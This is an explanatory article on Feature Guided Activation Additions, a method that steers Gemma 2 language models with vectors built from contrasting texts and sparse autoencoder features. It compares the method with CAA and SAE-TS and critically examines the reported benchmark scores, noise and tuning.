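# Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA): steering language models with selected sparse autoencoder features

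## What was FGAA designed to improve?

Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA) is a method for changing what a language model writes without retraining it or editing its prompt. It adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while the model generates text. Several older methods also do this, and FGAA differs from them mainly in how it gets the vector. It compares texts that show a wanted behaviour with texts that don't, uses a second neural network to find recognisable features that separate the two groups, and computes a vector that should make the model's writing show more of those features.

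Soo, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, argue that existing steering methods are often imprecise and that their influence on the output is hard to interpret. Three authors at Raffles Institution, a school in Singapore, posted the first version on 17 January 2025. The April 2025 revision has six authors and a new title, and the team presented the work at BuildingTrust, a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR 2025.

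### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector as the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any point the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a prediction of the next token.

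Since the layers communicate by addition, a person with access to the model can add something too. Steering is this operation:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering scale, which sets the strength of the steering. Later layers process the sum like any other residual stream state. As α increases from zero, the text moves towards the behaviour v represents, but if α is too large, the text degenerates, often into repetition.

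Prompting changes the model's input text, and fine-tuning changes its weights. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations, leaving the text and weights unchanged, and anyone can turn it off by removing the vector. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) hoped that steering might be more robust than prompting, which users can often subvert, and take fewer resources than fine-tuning, which needs a curated dataset. Their main worry was that nobody could predict what a given vector would do.

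### Steering with a difference of means

In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used a single pair of prompts to find a v that represents a concept. They subtracted the model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love". With that vector added, the language model GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. They also tried a wedding vector at every layer. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with roughly 2% without steering.

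A vector computed from one pair of prompts is noisy, though. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which takes the average difference over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter for the wanted behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite. The subtraction was meant to cancel out everything the two prompts shared.

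CAA worked fairly well. On questions about corrigibility (whether a model accepts changes that its developers want to make), Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. A system prompt asking for corrigibility raised this to 0.79, and using the prompt and vector together raised it to 0.93. Making a vector took under five minutes on one GPU. But the results were uneven. On sycophancy, the same vector strength lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60 when it should have raised it.

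A small example shows why CAA works and where it can go wrong. Imagine a model whose residual stream holds only two numbers. The first is high when the text is about weddings, and the second is high when the text is formal. To steer the model toward weddings, someone collects two wedding texts, with activations (6, 5) and (4, 3), and two other texts, with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so the CAA vector is their difference, (4, 3). Adding it once to (1, 1), the average state of a non-wedding text, gives (5, 4), the average state of a wedding text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes the general case in the same geometric way. Adding the mean difference shifts all the negative examples so that their mean matches the mean of the positive ones.

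The mean difference also includes whatever else separates the two sets of texts. Here, the wedding texts happened to be more formal than the others, perhaps because they came from invitations, so the 3 in the vector pushes the model towards formality as well. Changing α doesn't help because it scales both numbers equally, giving (2, 1.5) at half strength and (8, 6) at double.

The problem is visible in the toy model because its two numbers have names, which the numbers in a real model lack. GPT-2-XL's residual stream has 1,600 numbers per token, and Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, wouldn't change the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason for any single number to mean something to a person. Someone inspecting a CAA vector therefore can't tell how much of it represents weddings and how much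 represents invitations.

There were signs of this problem before FGAA. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some examples, and suggests that the vectors in those cases encoded spurious factors instead of the behaviour. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) notes that CAA vectors for corrigibility may include features related to computer science and language modelling. Both papers concern multiple-choice pairs, where most confounders should cancel because the two prompts share a question. The version of CAA that Chalnev and colleagues tested, which the FGAA paper also used as a comparison, averages over all the tokens of free-form positive and negative texts. These texts have no matched question, so more confounders should remain in the vector.

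Later experiments have measured the leak more directly. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built two datasets of equal size for ten concepts, one with a natural spread of topics and one in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. They steered with a method similar to CAA that subtracts the average of all the concept groups instead of one neutral group. Its score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 when the topics were skewed. Deleting the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the stray topic caused the drop. The confounder was large and deliberately planted, so the drop shows a severe case rather than a typical one. In a less artificial case, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, took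 the mean difference between unsafe and safe answers and found components related to refusal in the resulting "unsafe" vector.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of giving the numbers names. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which learns to copy a model's activations while using only a few of its hidden units at a time. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, it has two steps:

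a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder first turns an activation vector x into a much longer list a, in which the function σ sets nearly every entry to zero. The units of this hidden layer are the features. The decoder then builds x̂, an approximation of x, by adding up one fixed vector for each active feature, scaled by how active the feature is. Training pushes x̂ to be close to x and a to be mostly zeros. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasises that the method needs only unlabelled activations, so nobody specifies which concepts to look for.

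For the toy model, a good SAE would learn a wedding feature with decoder vector (1, 0) and a formality feature with decoder vector (0, 1). Real SAEs are much bigger: the one that Chalnev and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 16,384 features. It comes from *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released the collection partly because training one like it costs more than most groups outside industry can afford. FGAA uses the same collection.

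Each feature still has to be interpreted, and at this scale another language model usually does this. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave a large model 40 short snippets with the active tokens marked and prompted it for a description. They then scored the description by how well a language model could use it to tell activating texts from other texts. They estimated that writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features.

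This kind of label describes the text that activates a feature, not the effect of amplifying the feature, which is what matters for steering.

### Steering with one feature, and what goes wrong

SAE steering uses the decoder vector of a single feature as v. In the toy model, this would fix the formality problem, because adding (1, 0) raises weddings and leaves formality unchanged. The method needs no example texts, and the vector comes with a label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic turned up this feature in *Golden Gate Claude*, the best-known case of the technique, and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

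Some concepts are hard to steer towards with a single SAE feature. A person has to choose the feature by searching through labels that another model wrote, and the right feature may not exist. Chalnev and colleagues wanted to steer Gemma-2-9B towards London, but found no feature in their SAE that was active only on London. They had to combine three features: one for large cities including London, one for cities in general and one for the United Kingdom. Some concepts are split across several features, and some rare ones seem to appear only in extremely large SAEs.

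Even when a feature is well labelled, steering with its decoder vector may have a very different effect from the one the label suggests. Chalnev and colleagues tested this by generating 896 short texts from Gemma-2-2B while steering with a feature's decoder vector. They then ran the texts back through the model and the SAE to see which features had become more active than in unsteered text. One feature they tried is active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The features whose activity rose most included ones for the number two, the space before a number and the last digit of a year, while the month feature itself was not among the top ten.

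This makes sense because the feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and in ordinary text a year often comes next. So the feature detects a month but makes the model more likely to output a year. Chalnev and colleagues say they cherry-picked this case, but they also found others, such as a feature that is active on the word "say" and whose decoder vector raises a feature for "hello".

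Later work suggests that the mismatch is common. Arad and colleagues gave thousands of Gemma 2 features an input score for how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens it is supposed to promote, and an output score for how much turning the feature up promotes those tokens. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature for the word "primary" had almost no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". In the first half of the network, features mostly acted as detectors and had output scores near zero. Chalnev and colleagues took their features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B's 26, about where that half ends, so the month feature is probably not very unusual.

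The labels don't show any of this. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) generated three sets of texts, one by steering with a chosen feature and two by steering with random other features. They then asked a judge model which set fitted the chosen feature's label. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked the right set about 49% of the time when labels were based on text that activates the feature, compared with 33% for guessing. With labels based on the tokens that the feature promotes, it was right about 56% of the time.

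### The two ideas that FGAA joins

FGAA borrows CAA's use of contrasting examples to define the behaviour, but it subtracts SAE features instead of raw activations. In the toy model, the result would be "weddings +4, formality +3" instead of CAA's unlabelled (4, 3), so a person could notice the formality and remove it. Nobody has to guess which of 16,384 features to use, and because the comparison can return several, a concept like London doesn't need its own feature.

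However, contrast can't solve the month problem. It selects features that are active when the model reads the wanted texts, so it selects them for what they detect. Adding up their decoder vectors could easily make the model produce years instead of months. Contrast may also miss the best set of these features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the top statistical scores is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks.

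The second idea, from Chalnev and colleagues, addresses this. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), learns from many trial vectors how each one changes the features of the generated text, then uses this to find a vector that should raise a chosen feature in the output. The vector for producing more mentions of months, for example, may look nothing like the month feature's decoder vector. But SAE-TS, as they tested it, still starts from features picked by hand, usually just one, whereas FGAA starts from the list that the contrast produces.

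## How does FGAA build a steering vector?

FGAA starts from two small sets of texts. To steer Gemma-2-2B towards love, Soo and colleagues used ten desired texts, including "I love you" and "You're my everything", and ten undesired ones, including "Hate" and "You mean nothing to me". The algorithm turns these texts into a list of features to raise, then turns the list into a vector. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) treats the two steps as separate design problems.

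### Comparing the texts in feature space

The first step is a subtraction:

v_diff = (mean of f(h(x)) over desired texts) − (mean of f(h(x)) over undesired texts)

Here h(x) is the residual stream at layer 12 when the model reads text x, and f is the SAE's encoder, whose output is averaged over all the tokens in the text. v_diff has 16,384 entries, one per feature. A positive entry means the feature is more active in the desired texts.

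The seemingly simpler approach of putting an ordinary CAA vector through the SAE can give a misleading picture of what the vector contains. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* tested this with a CAA vector for corrigibility from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and a Gemma Scope SAE trained on the pretrained version. The most active feature, number 4888, had an activation of 95.04. With a vector of zeros as input, the same feature was still the most active, at 89.06, and four of the top five features were the same for both vectors. The list of top features therefore contained almost no information about corrigibility.

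The cause is the encoder's bias, a fixed number it adds for each feature. Real activations have a large component that is present whatever the text is about. In the direction of feature 4888, this component is strongly negative, and the encoder has learned a bias of about +86 to cancel it, so most texts give a value near zero. Subtracting one text's activations from another's removes the shared component but not the bias, so the feature looks very active when it isn't. Making the vector longer doesn't help because it can't restore the missing component.

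Another problem is that an SAE's activations can't be negative, so a feature that is more active in the undesired texts gets a zero when it should get a negative number. Among the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. The missing negative value can also show up as a positive value for another feature. For example, the SAE gave a zero to feature 14004, which was active on the negative prompts, and a positive value to feature 3517, which points in nearly the opposite direction and was rarely active on any of the prompts.

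The paper suggests encoding each text before subtracting, as FGAA does. The encoder then receives only the kind of input it was built for, and the differences can be positive or negative. However, each comparison requires two encodings, and both contain some SAE error.

### Filtering the features

Most entries in v_diff are not useful, so FGAA applies three filters. Soo and colleagues developed them by looking at which features recurred across tasks, and they admit that it is hard to measure how well the filters work.

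The density filter sets an entry to zero if its feature is active on more than 1% of tokens (an activation density above 0.01). Soo and colleagues found that such features tend to dominate the difference even though they have little to do with the task. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies some dense features that track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. The activation of a feature like that could differ between two sets of texts just because the texts in one set are longer.

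Next, FGAA zeroes the features that are most active on the BOS token, the marker at the beginning of every text. Soo and colleagues say these features often introduced artefacts into the generated text and contributed little to the steering. The features probably survive the subtraction because FGAA averages over tokens. The BOS token produces the same activations in every text, since nothing comes before it, but it makes up half of the average in a two-token text and a twelfth in a twelve-token text. Its features therefore cancel only if the texts in the two sets have similar lengths. The density filter also misses some of them, because a feature that is active once per text can have a low density. Chalnev and colleagues list one BOS feature with a density of about 1%, right at the cutoff.

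To remove noise from weakly active features, the last filter keeps only the n₁ most positive and n₂ most negative entries and sets the rest to zero. The result is the target vector, t.

#### Why FGAA drops the negative features

The algorithm allows negative features, but Soo and colleagues set n₂ = 0 in their main tests. They had tried many combinations of n₁ and n₂ on the Anger and Praise tasks and found that adding negative features often made steering worse, especially when n₁ was low.

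Their explanation is that the positive features for a concept tend to form a cluster, while the negative ones are scattered. For praise, the positive list includes encouragement, admiration and good wishes. The negative list includes criticism and disappointment, as expected, but also possessive pronouns, humour and professional conduct. Suppressing all of these could remove features the model needs to write normal text. The negative list also depends heavily on which undesired texts someone picks.

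I think there is a further reason in how FGAA predicts effects.

The prediction model is trained on measured changes in feature activity. A feature that is almost never active in ordinary text can become much more active but hardly less, so the measurements contain little information about how to lower it.

The evidence against negative features is still limited. Soo and colleagues generated only 10 samples for each combination, on two tasks and one model. By contrast, *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* concludes that CAA vectors work partly by pushing features down. For seven behaviours, it found that between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most had negative differences. However, it infers its conclusion from the size of the differences and didn't test steering without the negative half.

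#### How many positive features to keep

Soo and colleagues fixed n₂ at zero and tried every n₁ from 1 to 8 for each task and model, with 30 samples per value, then used the best value. They kept the range small because each task has a few large differences followed by a long tail of small ones. On Anger and Praise, adding features past a certain point brought diminishing gains.

For Praise, though, they put this point somewhere between 6 and 11, so the best value may lie outside the range they searched. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) found that a different SAE-based method worked best with about 15 to 20 features and got worse with more. That method removes features irrelevant to the topic, which probably lets it use more features safely. FGAA ranks features by size alone, so a longer list would bring in more irrelevant ones.

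### Predicting what a vector will do

The target vector lists features that are active when the model reads the desired texts. Adding up their decoder vectors would be the obvious next step, but as Arad and colleagues found, features that detect a concept are often bad at producing it. FGAA instead uses the effect approximator from SAE-TS, a linear map that predicts how a steering vector x will change the features of the generated text:

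ŷ = xM + b

The matrix M has one row for each dimension of the residual stream and one column for each SAE feature, and b contains one constant per feature.

To train it for Gemma-2-2B, Chalnev and colleagues took 50,000 decoder vectors from a larger SAE (about 65,000 features) at the same layer and steered the model with each one. For each vector, they measured how the average activation of each feature in the smaller SAE changed, as they had for the month feature. Then they fitted M and b to minimise the squared error of the predictions.

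They applied each vector at its own strength α, chosen to raise the model's cross-entropy loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 0.5. This is important for why the method works.

#### Finding the best direction

The goal is a vector x of length 1 that raises the features in t as much as possible. Multiplying each predicted change by its weight in t and adding up the results gives a score for x:

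(xM + b)·t = x·(Mt) + b·t

The last term is the same for every x, so only x·(Mt) matters. This dot product equals ‖x‖ ‖Mt‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and Mt. Since x has length 1, the largest possible value is ‖Mt‖, which x reaches when it points in the same direction as Mt. The best unit vector is therefore

x = Mt/‖Mt‖

FGAA multiplies each target feature's column of M by the feature's weight, adds the results together and rescales the sum. The features won't necessarily rise in the proportions given by t, because if two features have the same weight, the one whose column has the larger norm contributes more to the sum.

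This calculation ignores what x does to features outside the target, which seems like a mistake because the aim was to avoid side effects. The more obvious approach is to use the pseudoinverse of M, which finds the vector whose predicted effects come closest to the intended effects across all 16,384 features, including those that should stay at zero.

Chalnev and colleagues tested the pseudoinverse on nine steering tasks with Gemma-2-2B. A judge model scored the text from 0 to 1 for the wanted behaviour and again for coherence, and they multiplied the two scores. At the best scale for each task, the pseudoinverse scored lower than SAE-TS on all nine tasks, averaging 0.120 against 0.360. Its average was also slightly below the 0.129 for plain SAE steering.

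Their explanation is that ignoring side effects works because of how α is chosen. Suppose two directions both raise a wedding feature by 0.1 per unit of α. One also disturbs many other features, so it reaches the loss limit at α = 20, while the cleaner one reaches it at α = 80. The recorded effects on the wedding feature are then 2 and 8. Both vectors have length 1 during training, so the approximator learns that the cleaner direction has four times the effect on the wedding feature, which means M already includes a penalty for side effects.

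The pseudoinverse may do so badly because of an extra factor in its solution. When MMᵀ is invertible, that solution is (MMᵀ)⁻¹Mt, which is the vector derived above multiplied by (MMᵀ)⁻¹. This factor amplifies the directions in which M predicts the smallest effects, where errors in the fitted map are likely to matter most.

#### Subtracting the bias

The full formula has a second term:

v_opt = Mt/‖Mt‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

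Soo and colleagues write W instead of M here, but it is the same matrix. The constants in b represent the part of the predicted change that doesn't depend on the added vector. According to Chalnev and colleagues, the largest entries in b belong to dense features, including some for the BOS token, one for repeated patterns and one that is active at nearly every position. Subtracting Mb/‖Mb‖ opposes this general change, and they suspect this is also why coherence scores rise slightly at low steering scales. The correction is the same for every task. Both terms have length 1, so it starts out as large as the term that represents the behaviour.

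SAE-TS uses the same formula with a single target feature. If t has a 1 for feature j and zeros everywhere else, Mt is column j of M. In one FGAA test, for Anger on Gemma-2-9B, the search selected n₁ = 1, and the one remaining feature happened to be the one the researchers had picked by hand for SAE-TS, so the two methods produced identical vectors.

### Adding the vector to the model

For their tests, Soo and colleagues rescaled v_opt to length 1, multiplied it by the steering scale α and added it to the residual stream at layer 12, at every token position. They rescaled the vectors from the other methods too, so that a given α adds a vector of the same length for each method. The best α was 80 for Love on Gemma-2-2B and 120 for Conspiracy on Gemma-2-9B. They used layer 12 because each layer needs its own effect approximator, and only layer 12 had public ones for these models.

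### An example: praise

The target vector for praise on Gemma-2-2B shows how the steps fit together. With n₁ = 3 and n₂ = 0, FGAA would keep these features:

| Feature | Label | Difference | Weight in t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4667 | Sentence starters and transitional phrases | 3.130 | 0.465 |
| 709 | Expressions of positive feedback and encouragement | 2.062 | 0.306 |
| 4267 | Positive adjectives and expressions of admiration | 1.545 | 0.229 |

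The weights come from L1 normalisation, which divides each entry by the sum of the entries' absolute values, here 6.737. FGAA then computes 0.465 times column 4667 of M, plus 0.306 times column 709, plus 0.229 times column 4267. It rescales the result to length 1 and subtracts the bias term.

Two of the labels fit praise well, but the feature with the most weight doesn't seem to be about praise. Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each SAE feature, lists this feature's activation density as 0.789%, just under the 1% cutoff. According to a second label on the site, it activates on words of agreement, concession or logical consequence, such as "agree" and "therefore". Agreement is closer to praise, though "therefore" isn't. The fifth feature on the full list, "Mathematical notation and statistical elements", is even harder to explain.

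The same thing happens with love, where the fourth-largest feature is "Coordinating conjunctions connecting clauses". The example texts may be the cause, since five of the ten love texts contain the word "and", as in "Your kindness and compassion fill my heart with adoration", and none of the ten undesired texts do. This is the same kind of confounder that affects CAA. The filters kept the feature because it isn't a BOS feature, has a large difference and is apparently rare enough. A person could delete the entry or write better examples, but the algorithm does neither automatically.

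### A puzzle about normalisation

Soo and colleagues report that L1 normalisation of t gave better steering vectors than L2 normalisation, which divides by the square root of the sum of squares. They aren't sure why, but suggest that L2 might overemphasise the largest features and lose information from moderately active ones.

This can't be right if the formula they print is the one they used. Both kinds of normalisation divide every entry of t by a single number. In the praise example, L1 gives weights of 0.465, 0.306 and 0.229, and L2 gives 0.772, 0.509 and 0.381, but the ratios between the features are exactly the same. The formula then divides Mt by its own length, which cancels any remaining difference. For any positive number c,

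M(ct)/‖M(ct)‖ = Mt/‖Mt‖

So the two versions should produce the same steering vector, which means either the code differs from the printed formula or the reported improvement is noise from the random sampling of texts. For example, the code might not rescale Mt before subtracting the bias term. The size of t would then matter, because L1 makes t smaller than L2 does whenever t has more than one feature, and a smaller t gives the bias term more influence. In that case, L1 might have done better because it changed the balance between the target and the bias, not because of how it treats moderately active features.

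## How well did FGAA steer Gemma 2 compared with the other methods?

FGAA had the highest average score of the four steering methods on both models that Soo and colleagues tested. Its lead was large on Gemma-2-2B but about half that size on Gemma-2-9B, where most of it came from one of the nine goals.

### The test

Soo and colleagues took most of their test from Chalnev and colleagues, so the scores in the two papers are comparable. The nine goals are anger, Christian evangelism, conspiracy theories, French, London, love, praise, wanting to die, and weddings. Both Gemma 2 models are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. For each goal and method, Soo and colleagues added the steering vector at layer 12 and had the model continue "I think" 100 times, for 33 tokens each time. FGAA used an SAE with 16,384 features for each model.

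OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini rated the texts from 1 to 10, once for the wanted behaviour and once for coherence, which included grammar. The behaviour criteria were short and fairly loose. For love, a text only had to contain words about love or express the sentiment, so an FGAA sample in which the writer loves a couple's wedding photos would presumably count.

Soo and colleagues rescaled the behaviour and coherence ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get the Behavioral-Coherence Score (BCS), which penalises a method that does well on one rating by sacrificing the other. For example, a method that produces broken sentences about weddings might get 0.9 for behaviour and 0.3 for coherence, while one that produces decent text but mentions weddings less often might get 0.6 for both. Both average 0.6, but their BCS values are 0.27 and 0.36. Unsteered text gets roughly zero, however coherent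 it is, because it almost never shows the behaviour by chance.

A score of 1 can't be reached in practice. Chalnev and colleagues measured a coherence of only 0.64 for unsteered text from Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because small base models ramble and the texts stop mid-sentence. A vector that produced the behaviour every time without changing coherence would therefore score about 0.64. FGAA scored 0.61 for weddings on this model, which is close to that.

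The ceiling can rise a little because the bias term in SAE-TS and FGAA seems to raise coherence at low steering scales, to about 0.71 for SAE-TS. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with this term alone at a scale of 100, nearly every text contained a proper noun, and they worried that gpt-4o-mini was rating texts as more coherent because of the proper nouns. If so, the scores for FGAA and SAE-TS are slightly inflated relative to those for CAA and SAE steering, which don't use the bias term. But a rise in coherence from 0.64 to 0.71 would increase the BCS by only about 11%, which is too little to explain why FGAA's average on 2B is more than twice CAA's.

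There is some evidence that gpt-4o-mini is a reasonable judge of steered text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, report an earlier check from AxBench in which five people each rated 30 steered texts from Gemma-2-9B. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between two people. However, that check used a three-point scale and different instructions, and 0.57 isn't very high agreement.

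The BCS also doesn't measure variety across texts. At scales above 160, the SAE-TS vector for London made Gemma-2-2B write almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city. Each text could get a decent score even though the texts were nearly useless as a set. These scales were well above the best one, so the problem shouldn't have affected the main results much.

### The scores

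Each score below appears to be the highest average the method reached at any steering scale tried, as Chalnev and colleagues reported theirs. Bold marks the best method for each goal and model.

| Goal | CAA, 2B | SAE, 2B | SAE-TS, 2B | FGAA, 2B | CAA, 9B | SAE, 9B | SAE-TS, 9B | FGAA, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.155 | 0.078 | 0.264 | **0.322** | **0.241** | 0.162 | 0.236 | 0.212 |
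| Christian | 0.350 | 0.090 | 0.355 | **0.482** | **0.380** | 0.174 | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Conspiracy | 0.352 | 0.229 | 0.336 | **0.373** | **0.420** | 0.275 | 0.320 | 0.413 |
| French | 0.274 | 0.047 | 0.304 | **0.391** | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.391 | **0.441** |
| London | 0.033 | 0.004 | **0.557** | 0.519 | 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.341 | **0.343** |
| Love | 0.326 | 0.149 | 0.432 | **0.580** | 0.380 | 0.107 | 0.288 | **0.544** |
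| Praise | 0.170 | 0.306 | 0.268 | **0.591** | 0.252 | 0.425 | 0.538 | **0.579** |
| Want to die | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.220 | **0.364** | 0.145 | **0.170** | 0.129 | 0.127 |
| Wedding | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.551 | **0.610** | 0.265 | 0.290 | **0.571** | 0.560 |
| Average | 0.220 | 0.140 | 0.365 | **0.470** | 0.273 | 0.227 | 0.347 | **0.398** |

On Gemma-2-2B, FGAA was best on eight of the nine goals, and its average score was 29% higher than SAE-TS's. The biggest improvement was on Praise, where it scored 0.591 and the next-best method, SAE steering, scored 0.306. The exception was London, where SAE-TS did better. CAA and SAE steering both failed almost completely on that goal, and Chalnev and colleagues found that even at high scales, those two methods didn't produce mentions of London.

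The results on Gemma-2-9B are much more mixed. FGAA was best on four goals and CAA on three, while SAE steering and SAE-TS won one each. FGAA came last on "Want to die", although all four methods did badly on it. The "Love" goal accounts for 56% of FGAA's lead over SAE-TS. Without it, FGAA averages 0.380 and SAE-TS averages 0.354.

Soo and colleagues' table doesn't support their remark that CAA does better on sentiment-based tasks in the larger model. FGAA beat CAA by 0.164 on Love and 0.327 on Praise, which are both about sentiment, and CAA was the worst of the four methods on Praise. CAA's three wins were on Anger, Christian and Conspiracy, and only Anger is clearly a sentiment.

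They also suggest that FGAA's effectiveness changes non-linearly with model size, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) repeats this as a finding. Results from two models can't show this, because a straight line fits any two points. Another problem is that both models were steered at layer 12, which is nearly halfway through Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers but less than a third of the way through Gemma-2-9B's 42. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose the best layers for CAA in four other models. These layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through three of the models, and later in the fourth. If Gemma is similar, layer 12 is a good place to steer the 2B model but too early in the 9B model, and FGAA's lower scores on 9B might have little to do with size.

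### How much of the difference is noise?

FGAA and SAE-TS used identical steering vectors for Anger on Gemma-2-9B, but they scored 0.212 and 0.236. The difference of 0.024 can't come from the methods and probably comes from the random sampling of texts, so it gives a rough idea of the noise in the results.

The overlap with Chalnev and colleagues gives a better estimate than a single pair of scores. Both teams tested CAA, SAE steering and SAE-TS on the same nine goals and two models, which makes 54 pairs. The typical difference (the root mean square) is also about 0.024, and the largest is 0.064, for CAA on the Christian goal in the 9B model. Some of these differences may have other causes, such as a different choice of example texts for CAA. Still, a gap between two methods on a single goal probably needs to be around 0.05 to mean much.

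By this standard, seven of FGAA's eight wins on 2B are large enough to take seriously. The exception is Conspiracy, where it beat CAA by 0.021. Its loss on London, by 0.039, is also too small to mean much. On 9B, only the win on Love is clearly bigger than the noise, and the win on French is borderline at just under 0.05. CAA's three wins, by 0.005, 0.016 and 0.006, are too small to show that it is better on those goals. For most goals on the larger model, we can't tell from the table which method is best.

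The overlap also counts in FGAA's favour, because it shows that Soo and colleagues didn't make FGAA look better by running the older methods badly. Chalnev and colleagues reported averages of 0.217, 0.129 and 0.360 for CAA, SAE steering and SAE-TS on 2B, and 0.253, 0.218 and 0.338 on 9B. Soo and colleagues got slightly higher averages for all three methods on both models.

FGAA's average leads over SAE-TS, 0.105 on 2B and 0.051 on 9B, are probably real for these nine goals, since averaging over them cancels much of the sampling noise. It's less clear that the leads would hold for other goals, because they vary so much from one goal to the next. Treating the nine goals as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.18 for the lead on 2B and −0.01 to 0.12 on 9B. These intervals are only a guide, because the goals weren't picked at random and most come from earlier steering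 work. Like the rest of the evidence, they suggest that FGAA is quite likely better than SAE-TS on 2B, but the case on 9B is weak.

### The extra tuning that FGAA received

Soo and colleagues chose n₁, the number of features FGAA keeps, separately for each goal and model, using the same goals and the same judge as in the final test. SAE steering and SAE-TS each used one hand-picked feature, and CAA had no similar setting to tune. FGAA's scores therefore come from the best of eight vectors, while the other methods had one vector each. A fairer test would have tried eight candidate features for SAE-TS, or fixed one value of n₁ for all the goals.

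It is hard to tell how much this helped. The search used only 30 texts per value, so its results were nearly twice as noisy as the final scores, and it probably often missed the best n₁. Tuning also doesn't always inflate results by much. Raj chose the layer and strength of CAA vectors on one set of questions, then tested the same settings on new questions. The average gain in the wanted behaviour was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. But Raj used 68 to 300 questions per behaviour to choose the settings, which is a firmer basis than 30 short texts.

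The tuning can't plausibly explain a gap as large as FGAA's 0.324 lead over SAE-TS on Praise in the 2B model, but it could explain a good part of the smaller gaps on 9B.

### What steering did to the model's other abilities

A model steered to write about love might do so coherently but get worse at other tasks, so Soo and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B in two ways. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, on 100 records of web text with the vectors for all nine goals. They also ran two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, but only with the vectors for Anger, Christian and Conspiracy, to save computing time. They tested every method on the same questions, the first five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and the first ten from each MMLU-Pro category.

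All four methods degraded the model in a similar way as the steering scale increased. Perplexity began to climb noticeably at a scale of around 40, although SAE steering did more damage than the others before that point. Scores on both multiple-choice tests stayed near the unsteered level below a scale of about 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving recognisable answers.

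Soo and colleagues conclude that scales below 50 can change behaviour while preserving capabilities. But the main table reports scores at each method's best scale, which can be much higher. For Love on 2B, FGAA's best scale was 80, well into the range where multiple-choice scores were falling. Chalnev and colleagues also found that SAE-TS worked best for London at 100. So the model that scored 0.580 for Love had probably lost some of its general ability, and a user who stayed below 50 to avoid this would get weaker steering than the table shows. The BCS doesn't reflect this loss because it only measures whether 33 tokens of text are coherent.

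At low scales, MMLU-Pro scores rose slightly with CAA, SAE steering and SAE-TS, but not with FGAA. Soo and colleagues suggest that the other three vectors added a little noise that helped the model, and that FGAA's scores stayed flat because its vectors are more precisely targeted. With so few questions, the rise could easily be due to chance.

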